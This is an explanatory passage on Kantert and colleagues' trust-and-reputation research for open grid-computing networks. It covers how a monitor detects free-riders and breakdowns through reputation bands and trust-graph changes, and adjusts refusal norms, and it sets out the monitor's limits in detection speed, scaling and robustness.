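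Kantert and colleagues tested these measures in simulations, including one in which 50 agents joined a grid of 100. Free-riders and egoists were easy to distinguish because few agents trusted them. Strategic agents looked much like honest ones at first, and their prestige and authority fell behind only in the long run. Altruists worked for everyone, which made the other types harder to identify.

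The researchers grouped the agents by type, which they already knew, and published one example run for each measure. The results therefore show that the types differ on average, which is much easier to show than that agents whose type is unknown can be sorted correctly.

#### Recognising a breakdown

For a quick overview, the monitor sorts agents into three bands by reputation.

| Reputation | How Kantert describes these agents | What a large band suggests |
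|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Very trustworthy | The network is stable |
| 0 to 0.5 | Suspicious, or new | An attack, or many newcomers |
| Below 0 | Mostly isolated | A breakdown, if the other two bands are very small |

These bands may reveal a breakdown too late. The honest agent with a score of 0.14 is in the middle band. If all honest agents had that score and refused anyone below 0.2, cooperation would already have stopped, but the monitor would report a suspected attack or wave of newcomers. The bands fit Kantert's grid better, because agents there refuse one another completely only when scores are negative.

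The trust graph can reveal more because it keeps each partner's ratings separate. The free-riders' 15 bad ratings lower the honest agent's overall reputation but don't affect its links with honest partners. Kantert therefore argues that grouping agents by these links still works during a breakdown. That seems right for the early stages, but the links also weaken once honest agents start giving one another bad ratings for refusals.

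The monitor can also look for sudden changes in who works with whom:

change = links that appeared or disappeared ÷ number of agents

Some links always change, but Kantert found that a threshold of 0.1 to 0.2 worked best for detecting a disturbance. Among 100 agents, that means 10 to 20 changed links between two periods. This measure can alert the monitor before any agent's speedup has dropped.

#### Changing the norms

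A norm names a role and an action, and states the consequences under different conditions. The most important one here is the norm on refusals that Kantert and colleagues changed in the newcomer experiment:

- **Role:** worker
- **Action:** refusing a job
- **If the submitter's reputation is above α:** the worker gets a bad rating
- **If the submitter's reputation is α or lower:** the worker gets no rating

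If newcomers start with a reputation of 0.1 and α is 0, an agent that refuses a newly arrived free-rider gets a bad rating. If the monitor raises α to 0.2, the same refusal has no consequences, so free-riders can't use their starting reputation to lower honest agents' reputations. But honest newcomers then take longer to integrate, as that experiment showed.

If a breakdown has begun, Kantert recommends relaxing the norms so that agents can work for partners they trust without being punished for refusing others. The monitor usually changes the reputation limits as well. In the example, lowering the minimum score for cooperation from 0.2 to 0.1 would let the honest agent with a score of 0.14 find partners again, and three good ratings would bring it back above the old minimum. This works only if honest agents still score higher than free-riders, because otherwise a lower minimum lets both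 back in.

Punishing refusals more harshly when too many agents refuse can make matters worse. Suppose an overloaded worker refuses 45 per cent of requests and gets a rating of 1 for each unit it completes. If each refusal is rated −0.5, its weighted score is (0.55 − 0.225) ÷ (0.55 + 0.225), or 0.42. If the monitor doubles the penalty to −1, the score drops to 0.10, which is below the bar. Kantert reports from experience that sanctions often lead to a breakdown when most agents break the norm. He prefers to offer larger rewards for the desired conduct. If agents still don't respond, the monitor can conclude that the norm is probably too demanding.

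### How far the monitor can help

Kantert writes that relaxing the norms let the grid recover after large groups of free-riders caused a breakdown. His experiments with newcomers and strategic agents don't test this directly, because neither starts with honest agents already refusing one another. They are better evidence that the monitor can limit an attack than that it can repair a breakdown.

The monitor took about 25,000 ticks on average to detect the strategic agents. If 15 free-riders joined, and every agent submitted a ten-unit job every 1,600 ticks (the length of a job in the newcomer experiment), each agent would have submitted two jobs after 3,200 ticks. An honest agent that started with 20 good ratings would then have 40 good and 30 bad, a score of 0.14. Free-riders are easier to recognise than strategic agents, so the monitor might detect them sooner, but it would have to be several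 times faster to act before honest agents' scores fell this far.

Detection also slows as the network grows. In 2015, Kantert and colleagues gave a limit of about 50,000 agents, because the running time of their graph measures grew with the square of the number of agents. There are about 1.25 billion pairs among 50,000 agents and 5 billion among 100,000.

In a dissertation, Kantert instead blames the algorithms that group the agents, and says that most of them have exponential running times. "Exponential" is probably a loose description, because in 2016 Kantert and colleagues reported much slower growth for both of the grouping algorithms they tested. Truly exponential running times would almost certainly make it impractical to group 50,000 agents. To save time, Kantert suggests starting each analysis from the previous one, since the trust graph usually changes slowly. This would help least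 during a breakdown, when the graph changes fast.

The monitor also has to learn which changes work in which situations. At first it varies the norms at random, measures the result, and tries something else if the network doesn't recover. It learns what works after a few attempts, but each attempt can be slow because agents take time to respond, and a community in its first breakdown may go through several failed attempts. The monitor can adjust only the norms its designers provided, so it can't invent a response to an unfamiliar attack.

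Published norms have an effect only if most agents apply them when rating one another. If attackers are in the majority, they can ignore the norms or elect their own monitor.

The monitor is also a single point of failure for changes to the norms. Kantert and colleagues acknowledged this in 2015, but noted that the grid can run without a monitor and that agents can elect a new one. During a breakdown, however, the agents would have to agree on a new one when they no longer trust one another.
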